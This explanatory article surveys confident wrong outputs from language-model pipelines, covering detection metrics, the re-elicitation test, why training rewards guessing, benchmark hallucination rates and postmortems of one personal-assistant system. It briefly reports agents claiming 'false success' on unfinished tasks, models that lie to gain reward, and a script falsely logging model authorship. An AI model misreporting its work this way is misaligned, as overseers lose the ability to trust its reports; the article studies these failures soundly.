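# Confident but incorrect outputs from language-model pipelines: detection, logging and error cataloguing

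## What counts as a confident wrong output

Language models generate text piece by piece, picking each piece according to probabilities learned from a large body of writing. Developers use them in chat assistants and in larger programs that summarize documents, answer customers or carry out office work. A confident wrong output is a false output that reads as fluently as a true one and gives the reader no sign of doubt. Researchers usually call such errors hallucinations, though they also use that word for several other things.

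In September 2025 the journal PNAS published a commentary on lymphoid tissue in the aging brain. Its two authors had used Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on language models, to turn a list of PubMed IDs (numbers that identify records in a large index of biomedical papers) into formatted references. They did not check the result. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the affair, reports that most of the dozen or so references did not turn up in public databases. The journal retracted the commentary in July 2026, objecting also to a figure made with generative AI. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, observes that invented references are often correctly formatted, credited to real researchers and plausibly dated. Peer reviewers therefore find them hard to catch.

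### Pipelines and their records

A pipeline is software that passes data through several steps, at least one of which is a call to a language model. A pipeline for Copilot's task might read the ID numbers from a manuscript, fetch each record from PubMed, have a model format it as a reference and insert the result. A trace is the stored record of one run: the inputs, model calls, tool calls (requests to other software, such as a database search), intermediate results and output. An engineer could use the trace to check whether the model received the right record, and so whether the error arose in the lookup or the formatting.

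Traces accumulate whether or not anything goes wrong. A failure log is smaller because it holds only known failures, with one structured entry for each that records the cause, the fix and any later recurrence. An error catalogue sorts those entries into error classes, which are named groups of failures that share a mechanism, and keeps a definition, a count and the known fixes for each class. Wu (2026) describes a working example in *When Errors Become Narratives*. Over eight weeks, Wu and an AI coding assistant wrote postmortems of 22 incidents in Wu's personal-assistant system, which has about 40 scheduled jobs. They followed each incident from its trigger to the symptom the user saw. The postmortems amount to a failure log, and the index that sorts them into five classes is an error catalogue.

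### Where the term stops

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, because a flatly stated error gives the reader no cue to check it. They rejected plausibility as a criterion because current models are fluent by default and nearly every output would qualify. Their criterion applies to the text of the response, not to anything inside the model. Asking the model for a confidence score adds little. When Kim, Gal and colleagues requested a score from 0 to 100% with each answer, models consistently gave high scores to wrong answers and gave scores near zero almost only when declining to answer.

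Expressed uncertainty includes both a refusal to answer and a hedged reply such as "I am not sure, but maybe 1987". A grader with an answer key may mark either one wrong, but the reader knows to look further. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes does not help readers decide which answers to check, because it appears under right and wrong answers alike.

Crashes and timeouts are failures too, but people notice them because the output is missing or replaced by an error message. Wu treated such events as routine and wrote no postmortems for them. All 22 incidents were silent failures, in which the error signal never reached a person in a usable form. Silent failures and confident wrong outputs overlap only partly. One of Wu's jobs never ran because nobody had added it to the scheduler, so it failed silently but produced no output. A model that gives the wrong year for a treaty produces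 a confident wrong output even though no component is broken. Both descriptions fit the incidents Wu calls fail-plausible, in which the system turns an internal fault into coherent but false output. Both also fit a false success, in which an agent (a model that acts through other software) reports a task as done when the system's records show it is not.

The term "confident wrong output" implies no intent to deceive. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) separates the errors it studies from cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. The two can look identical to the reader but call for different remedies. Supplying a missing fact may help a model that lacks it, but will do little for a model whose training rewarded the falsehood.

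An output must also be wrong by some standard, and two are in common use. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) recounts that "hallucination" first meant content that was nonsensical or unfaithful to a supplied source, and later came to mean content that is false of the world. An output can meet one standard and fail the other. If a company's price list is out of date, a summary that repeats the old price is faithful to the list but false, while one that gives the current price is true but unfaithful. The references in the PNAS commentary failed both standards, because the papers did not exist and so could not match the ID numbers. If Copilot had returned a real paper with a different ID, a title search would have found the paper, and only comparing it with the requested ID would have exposed the mistake.

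Wu applies the source standard strictly. In one incident, a model gave a user irrelevant instructions for changing a macOS permission, and weeks later the advice turned out to be relevant to a real problem elsewhere in the system. Wu still classes it as fabrication because the model had no grounds for it. A pipeline's designer has to choose the standard for each step, since a summary should match its source document, while an answer to an open question should match the facts.

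### The re-elicitation test

Some confident errors vanish when the user rephrases the question, and others do not. Kim and colleagues built a test on this difference. It needs a question with a known answer and a set of test conditions: rewordings that keep the meaning and add no hints, changes to the accompanying instruction, and changes to decoding, the rule by which the software picks each piece of text from the model's probabilities. A grader marks every response as correct, as expressing uncertainty, or as a committed wrong answer. If the original response was not correct, the question receives one of three labels:

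- Recoverable: at least one condition produced the correct answer.
- Uncertain: no condition produced the correct answer, and at least one response expressed uncertainty.
- Persistent: every response was a committed wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues call a recoverable error a "semantic illusion", after an experiment in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, although they know it was Noah. They call a persistent error a "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive.

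Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, but the model sometimes answers KRAS G12D. Suppose a pipeline has returned G12D without a hedge. The tester writes ten rewordings of the question, such as "What does sotorasib act on?" and "Name the molecular target of sotorasib." The tester excludes "Does sotorasib target G12C or G12D?" because it contains the answer. If all ten responses name a wrong target, whether G12D or another, the error is persistent. If eight name a wrong target and two are "I don't know", it is uncertain. If even one response is correct, the error is recoverable, including when the other nine are five G12Ds and four "I don't knows".

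The formal rule labels questions rather than responses, and it applies whenever the original response was not correct. So if the model first replies "I don't know" but answers a reworded version correctly, the question counts as a hallucination. For a failure log, it is safer to run the test only on outputs already known to be both confident and wrong.

The choice of ten rewordings is based on tests by Kim and colleagues, who used 30 rewordings and five decoding settings, mainly on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with factual questions from two public benchmarks. When they cut the set to about ten rewordings, the labels agreed with those from the full pool at a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Decoding mattered less. Llama's responses matched word for word across conditions only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed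 85% of the time. For a shorter version of the test, they recommend about ten rewordings with little or no randomness in the decoding.

The rate of persistent errors sets only an upper limit on the share of facts the model never learned, because further rewordings can turn a persistent error into a recoverable one but not the reverse. Correct answers are rare even for recoverable questions. Gemma answered the median recoverable question correctly on 17% of rewordings, and Llama on 13%. If a share *p* of all possible rewordings brings out the right answer and the tester draws *n* of them independently, the chance of missing every one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. On this simple model, a test with ten rewordings would mistake a typical recoverable error for a persistent one about 16% of the time with Gemma (0.83¹⁰) and 25% with Llama (0.87¹⁰). With 30 rewordings, both figures fall below 2%.

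The limit also depends on the instructions. Under three instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were persistent, 62% recoverable and 2% uncertain. When Kim and colleagues added a fourth instruction, which invited the model to say "I don't know" if unsure, the persistent share fell to 4% and the uncertain share rose to 32%. The models were the same, but questions they never got right had mostly moved from persistent to uncertain. The two shares together hardly changed (38% before, 36% after). A tester who invites "I don't know" as an answer should therefore add the persistent and uncertain rates to get the upper limit.

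Lucky guesses complicate this reading in the opposite direction. A model that is only guessing between G12C and G12D will soon give the right answer, and its error will look recoverable. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by defining knowledge as accessible if some tested condition elicits the correct answer. For knowledge in the everyday sense, the limit is less reliable, especially when a question has only a few plausible answers.

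### One word, several definitions

Most research on hallucination does not use the strict definition. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 32 (35%) define the term as confident or plausible error. Another 36 count any factual error, however hesitant, 19 mean unfaithfulness to a source, and 4 mean inconsistency within a response. The team also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before showing them its own definitions. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. The survey sample is small, and the researchers who classified the papers favor the strict definition. Even so, readers cannot compare hallucination rates from different papers without knowing what each paper counted.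 Confusing hallucination with uncertainty also affects detection, since the methods that Kim and colleagues tested caught expressed uncertainty more often than confident error.

"Confabulation" is worse, because two of its current meanings nearly contradict each other. Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. They explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them. Kim and colleagues use the word for errors that stay wrong however the tester asks. If a model asked for the target of sotorasib wavers between G12C and G12D, it is confabulating according to Farquhar and colleagues but has a semantic illusion according to Kim and colleagues. If it gives a new wrong target every time, it fits both definitions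 of confabulation. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is not simply between rival groups. The older sense, used by Farquhar and colleagues, remains in use: *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulated answers as arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated generations. The terms "recoverable" and "persistent" avoid this ambiguity.

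### Scoring a detector

A detector is any procedure that flags outputs as probably wrong. It may be a database lookup, a statistical score or a judge (a language model that grades another model's output or trace). Suppose a detector examines 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Output is wrong | Output is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Detector passes it | 20 | 830 | 850 |
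| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 80 wrong outputs that the detector flags are true positives, and the 70 right outputs that it flags are false positives. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, here 80 of 150, or 53%. Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because this detector classifies 91% of the outputs correctly, and one that never flagged anything would be right on 90%.

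The definition of "wrong" affects these figures. Suppose the detector flagged 80 of the 100 wrong outputs, including all 40 that were replies of "I don't know". It then caught only 40 of the 60 confident errors, a recall of 67% on the outputs that most need catching. For this reason, Kim and colleagues compute recall separately for recoverable, persistent and uncertain responses.

Many detectors give each output a score, and the user picks a threshold above which outputs are flagged. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random wrong output scores higher than a random right one, with ties counting half. If two wrong outputs score 0.9 and 0.6 and three right ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the wrong output scores higher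 in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every wrong output scores higher than every right one.

Precision depends on how common errors are, but AUROC does not. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong and the detector kept its recall and false-alarm rate, its AUROC would not change. It would flag 8 wrong outputs and 77 right ones, so its precision would drop from 53% to 9%.

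## Why models give confident wrong answers, and how often

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, software adjusts the model until its probabilities fit a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model so that it follows instructions and makes fewer false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident wrong outputs to both stages. Pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible guesses. The model keeps guessing after post-training because, on the usual tests, a guess has a better expected score than an admission of ignorance. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature* and adds an experiment on four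 commercial models.

### Why pretraining leads to errors

Language models rarely misspell words, but they often get birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues explain the difference by comparing generating valid text with classifying statements as valid or invalid. Spelling follows patterns, so a classifier can learn to recognize misspellings it has never seen. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a classifier that hasn't seen the date can only guess. Generating valid text is at least as hard as classifying it, because the model has to favor valid statements over all the invalid ones it could produce.

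The formal version of this argument divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts *V* and errors *E*, and assumes that the training text contains no errors. It then uses a classification test in which half the examples come from the distribution of the training text and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier by accepting a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and rejecting it otherwise.

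In words, the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice its misclassification rate on this test. In symbols, with *g* for the rate of generated errors and *m* for the misclassification rate:

*g* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far off the model's probabilities are overall. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of training text those texts make up.

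The factor of 2 comes from treating the two kinds of misclassification separately. When the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|. The error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so it is at least twice as probable in the model's output as in the test. When the classifier rejects a valid text, the model has given too little probability to something that occurs in training. If δ is small, the model still puts about as much total probability on rejected texts as the training distribution does. Rejected valid texts account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that probability, since there are at most |*V*| of them and each gets 1/|*E*| or less. The rest falls on errors.

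A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model misclassified 20% of the test examples and δ were 0.01, it would generate errors at least 38% of the time.

### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a limit from the training data. The singleton rate is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the data, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the data holds ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and two from the obituaries of people mentioned nowhere else. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. By an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next such statement would concern somebody new is also about 20%.

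A base model cannot know a birthday that was missing from its training data, but it tends to supply a date anyway. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" predicts that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The errors need not be on the facts that appeared once, which are used to estimate how many never appeared.

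The full statement subtracts some corrections. With *s* for the singleton rate and *N* for the number of training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

*g* ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, with a perfectly calibrated model and 100 million examples, the corrections total about 2 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least 18%. With one million examples, that minimum falls to about 8%. Most national capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the formula guarantees no minimum error rate. Models seldom get capitals wrong in practice.

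Some errors have causes other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It receives text in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K instead of letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spells out the word and answers correctly. Missing facts also don't easily explain invented references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that references are a notorious source of hallucinations, even though they should have a low singleton rate because a published paper usually appears in many places. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The recoverable errors that Kim and colleagues counted, in which a model answers correctly when the question is reworded, also need another explanation.

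### Calibration

The term δ is a weak measure of calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, an evaluator groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

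Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 22 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points in the first group (90% against 75%) and 5 points in the second (60% against 55%). The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, which is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 points.

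Pretraining pushes δ toward zero. If the probabilities above the threshold were too high or too low as a group, rescaling them all would improve the model's fit to its training text, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining, but they note that post-trained models may be less well calibrated.

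Good calibration does not prevent confident wrong output. A calibrated model that knows nothing about a person's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. If it then states one date as fact, it is almost certainly wrong, and the reader never sees the 1/365. In two extreme cases from Kalai and colleagues, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that is always right and reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%.

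### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the argument, gives the example of guessing a birthday at random, which has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point.

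Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades chat responses on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose among training data, methods and finished models, so a change that removes many errors but also loses a few correct answers will look worse to them.

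Examiners have long discouraged guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L*. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If the examiner wants people to answer only when they are more than *t* sure, *L*/(1 + *L*) has to equal *t*, so the penalty is *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Someone who is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while someone who is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. At exactly 75% the two choices are equal. The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, evidently by mistake, and the *Nature* version has 3. Giving 0.75 points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same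 incentive.

The new part of the proposal is an "open rubric", which means printing the scoring rule in the question. The right penalty depends on the use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for an elevator. A model that sees the penalty can adjust to it, so there is no need to agree on one penalty for every use. The proposal would also add these rules to the main benchmarks, because a few specialized hallucination tests have little influence when many other tests reward guessing.

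For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. When the question contained no scoring rule, the safeguard cut Gemini's wrong answers from 28% to 9% but lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%. The other three models also made fewer errors but lost accuracy. When the question stated the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at all four penalties tried (0, 1, 3 and 9). With a penalty of 0, the model had no reason to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead.

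Stating the penalty did not eliminate overconfidence. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, though several writers have called it inevitable in general. A program that answers from a calculator and a database, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Their inequality implies that such a program cannot be calibrated in the required sense, because its δ is large enough to make the lower limit on errors uninformative. The proof therefore explains where errors come from but sets no minimum error rate for the post-trained models that people use.

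OpenAI argues that even with better models and search tools, accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone can determine. When a search finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing. Small models can abstain too. One that knows no Māori can simply say so, while one that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

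Kalai and colleagues grant that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so a test that states one differs from ordinary use. They also grant that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves no room for hedges such as "I would guess". Their experiment shows that the scoring rule determines whether a safeguard looks worthwhile, but they did not train any models under the new rule. That developers who adopted it would produce models with fewer errors is therefore still a conjecture. The mathematics of guessing is sound, but it is unclear how much of today's error rate comes from the way benchmarks are scored.

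### Abstaining, seen from inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or declines. One line of work traces some hallucinations to circuits (small sets of components that together produce a behavior) that recognize names. On this account, the model declines by default, but a signal that the name is familiar suppresses that default. These hallucinations occur when the model recognizes the name but lacks the particular fact.

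Behavioral tests are consistent with this explanation. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented artworks and papers, and on real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and struggled more with the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure item leaves just enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess. They observed only the answers, so their result cannot confirm what happens inside the models.

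Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, a study from September 2026, examined the internals of ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters:

- Qwen 3.5 (4B and 9B)
- Gemma 3 (4B and 12B)
- Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B
- Ministral 3 (3B and 14B)
- Phi-4-mini and Phi-4 (4B and 14B)

Before a model writes anything, it scores every piece of text it could begin with. The researchers took the highest score among openings that lead to an answer and subtracted the highest score among openings that lead to an abstention, such as "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence". If this margin is positive, the model leans toward answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

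They computed this margin for a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no definite answer, and others came with a passage or set of documents that lacked the necessary information. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had some information about which questions they could not answer. But the margin favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

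To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one. They tuned the gates to widen the difference in margin between answerable and unanswerable questions, then applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them all. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted the pressure, a median of 5.2% of all components. Components that favor answering were concentrated in earlier layers, and those that favor abstaining came later. When a model correctly abstained, the running total still favored answering until about 80% of the way through the layers, then dropped sharply. When it wrongly answered, the running total kept rising until about 90%, and the late correction was too small to reverse it.

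Interventions only partly support this. Strengthening the abstaining components up to threefold cut the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised the rate of needless abstentions from 32% to 42%. Surprisingly, switching off the components labeled as favoring answers mostly turned abstentions into answers, so the labels are only approximate. The researchers explain this effect by saying that these components also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

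This account also differs from the one about familiar names. In that account, models abstain by default and answer only when something suppresses the abstention. In the ten models, a lean toward answering builds up first, and abstention comes later as a correction. The difference may come from the questions, since a passage with a missing sentence poses a different problem from an obscure name. Nguyen and colleagues tried to explain only why models answer unanswerable questions. They did not address wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the more common worry in a pipeline that looks up facts.

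### Error rates on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026. Each response is correct (*C*), incorrect (*I*), partially correct (*P*) or not attempted (*A*), and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three figures for each model:

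- Accuracy = *C* / (*C* + *I* + *P* + *A*)
- Hallucination rate = *I* / (*I* + *P* + *A*)
- Net score = 100 × (*C* − *I*) / (*C* + *I* + *P* + *A*)

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It is a poor measure of how often a user will meet an error. The net score applies the penalty rule with *L* = 1, so it favors answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

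Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA without stating any scoring rule. Their results, to which the formulas are applied in the lower half of the table, show how far these measures can diverge.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Hallucination rate | 96.7% | 24.8% |
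| Net score | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 78.9% | 56.5% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini because it answers nearly every question, but when it lacks the correct answer, it almost always gives a wrong one instead of declining. GPT-5-mini has no less knowledge, since it got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2% when the question instructed both models to make their best guess. Neither is reliable on these questions. Even GPT-5-mini, which declines more often, was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered when it was free to decline.

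The strongest current models answer far more questions correctly, but the same trade-off appears among them. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 in its "Max" setting leads Artificial Analysis' board on both accuracy, with 79%, and net score, with 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, is therefore about 57% (between 51% and 63%, given the rounding). Of its answers graded either right or wrong, about 13% were wrong.

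Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate on the board, 4%. Whatever their accuracy, they answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly. Their accuracy is at most roughly 66%, because a higher figure would put their net scores among the top three. Claude Fable 5.2 therefore answers at least a dozen more questions in every hundred correctly, but it is also far more likely to answer wrongly when it does not know. LFM3-1.7B ranks third for low hallucination rate, at 8%, though judging by its name it has only 1.7 billion parameters. A low rate does not show wide knowledge, since a program that declined every question would score 0%.

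The right model for a pipeline depends on what happens to wrong answers. The more knowledgeable model may be the better choice if a later step can check each answer against a database, but a model that declines more often may do less damage if answers go straight to a customer.

### Error rates in longer conversations

Short questions with one right answer leave out much of what people do with these systems. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to cover three-turn conversations, starting from 950 questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model writes a follow-up question after each response, and every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. A judge then extracts individual claims, looks up the cited sources, including full PDFs, and checks whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim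 that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For programming, the judge instead flags any response that uses a nonexistent package, function or argument.

Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% and GPT-5.2 with reasoning had 53.8%. With search, the rates fell to 30.2% and 38.2%. Both models now have successors, so these figures describe early 2026, not the current state of the art. Within each company's range, larger and newer models had lower rates. Without reasoning or search, for example, the rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2.

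Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at making claims match real ones. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% with search, but 29.5% still said something that the source did not support. For GPT-5.2, 51.6% of claims made with search were unsupported in this way. Checking that a cited paper exists therefore catches only the smaller share of these errors. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

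Hallucination rates also rose in later turns in the three fields that required citations, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to the model's earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation and influence what it writes next. In programming the rate fell, probably because the questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

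The averages need some caution, partly because they combine a rate per claim in three fields with a rate per response in the fourth. The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%, a comparison based on just over 120 claims from one field. Some claims counted as hallucinations are also true, because a correct statement with a wrong citation fails the test.

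Most importantly, these rates come from questions that researchers chose because models find them hard. When Artificial Analysis made version 1.1, it removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models had not changed. Fan and colleagues also looked for specialized subjects on which little has been written. They cite a hallucination rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family without web browsing on LongFact, an older test that asks for long answers about well-documented topics. GPT-5's rate on HalluHard was 71.8%. Neither number is the error rate in ordinary use, which depends on what people ask and what material the model is given. Operators can learn that rate only from a sample of their own pipeline's outputs.

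## How a pipeline turns a fault into plausible text

A language model can write something false because an earlier step in the pipeline gave it bad input. The model may summarize or analyze that input competently, so a better-informed model might make the same error. Wu documents four incidents in which a personal-assistant system presented fabricated content as genuine, and argues that in all four "the model behaved exactly as trained", continuing fluently from the text it received. That description fits only three of them, because in the fourth a script produced the text after the model call failed.

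### The system and the study

The system connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord through OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. It has run on one Mac since March 2026 and can use models from eight providers. Besides answering messages, it runs scheduled jobs, some of which look for themes in stored notes and send the user a digest. Wu and an AI coding assistant tested it with 4,286 unit tests, each an automatic check of a small piece of code, and 827 broader checks that the system follows its own rules.

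The 22 incidents date from April 9 to June 2, 2026. To be included, an incident had to reach the live system, continue for some time while every automatic indicator looked normal, and have a complete postmortem.

The incidents come from one system over eight weeks, so their frequencies may not hold elsewhere. The two operators classified the incidents without independent annotators, and the assistant helped draft the paper. Wu concedes that other readers might disagree about whether two or three of the cases were silent. The study includes only failures found by the time it ended, so it may miss the best-hidden ones. Its strength is its detailed causal histories, which show how a particular fault became a particular false statement.

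### From a malformed character to a "platform crisis"

Every night, a job called "dream" looks for connections across about 290 notes. It works in two stages. In the first, a model extracts noteworthy points, or "signals", from the notes, and the software stores them in a cache. In the second, a model reads the stored signals and writes an analysis. Wu reconstructs what happened when the first stage met a malformed character:

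1. Some text collected from the web contained a stray surrogate, which is half of a two-part code for a single character and is invalid on its own.
2. The surrogate caused an error while the software was writing a request to the model, which left the request incomplete.
3. The adapter, the component that forwards requests to model providers, rejected the incomplete request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". JSON is the format in which the software writes its requests.
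4. A logging function printed diagnostic messages to standard output, the channel that command-line programs use for their results. Diagnostics normally go to a separate channel, standard error.
5. The script that had started the first stage captured everything on standard output and stored it in the cache as signals.
6. The model in the second stage, prompted to find signals that crossed different fields, received error messages in their place. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models.)
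7. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The adapter correctly rejected the request, and its message correctly identified the problem. The error occurred in steps 4 and 5, when the software stored that message as data. The cache then contained text, as expected, and the second stage had no separate signal that the first had failed. Sending the diagnostics to standard error would have prevented this, and that change became the main repair.

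Wu suggests that the model wrote about a platform crisis because that was the most likely story to fit a collection of error codes. This explanation of one incident is reasonable but untested. A model behaving "as trained" could still have replied that its input consisted of error messages.

### Alerts, unlabeled context and a script without a model

The model gave irrelevant advice about a macOS permission because the system had saved an alert from a monitoring program in the chat history as an ordinary assistant message. Thirty-six minutes after the alert, the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert, and told the user to give the Mac's job scheduler full disk access. A chat model answers from the whole history it receives, and the alert looked like part of the conversation.

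The same system also mixed up notes and control instructions, with a different result. An agent finished a task and saved some notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a filename that the software reserved for its own use. Any text in that file switched on a mode in which the model sends a fixed code when nothing needs attention, and another component deletes the code before the reply goes out. For 13 hours, the user got an empty reply to every message because that component deleted the model's text instead of delivering it.

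In the fabricated release, the added context was true. The pipeline gave the model a list of the day's "high-alignment" papers, apparently those closest to the user's own project, to enrich an evening digest. The model inferred that the project must have shipped. Its output included an announcement of a community release, with a version number that existed only in the project's internal change log and a made-up source label. Wu blames missing provenance, meaning that the list had no label identifying its source and purpose. Checking the accuracy of each item on the list would not have exposed this problem.

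When a weekly review job could not get a response from its model, a fallback script filtered lines from the source material and presented the leftover section headings as the review. It also recorded in a status file that a model had written the text, because the code always set that field to "true". The fabricated review looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. Because of the false status entry, a search of the records for failed model calls could have missed it.

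### Faults that leave bad input behind

Other faults only produce bad input, from which a model can then fabricate text. One is parsing a model's output by line position. Suppose a prompt asks for a source, a title and a row of dashes on separate lines for each news item. The parser treats every three lines as one item, with the source first and the title second. If the model omits the second item's source, the parser takes that item's title as its source and the dashes as its title, and every later item shifts in the same way. A fault of this kind in Wu's system sent users messages with a separator in place of the title. Asking the model to label each field, and parsing by label, limits the error to the missing field.

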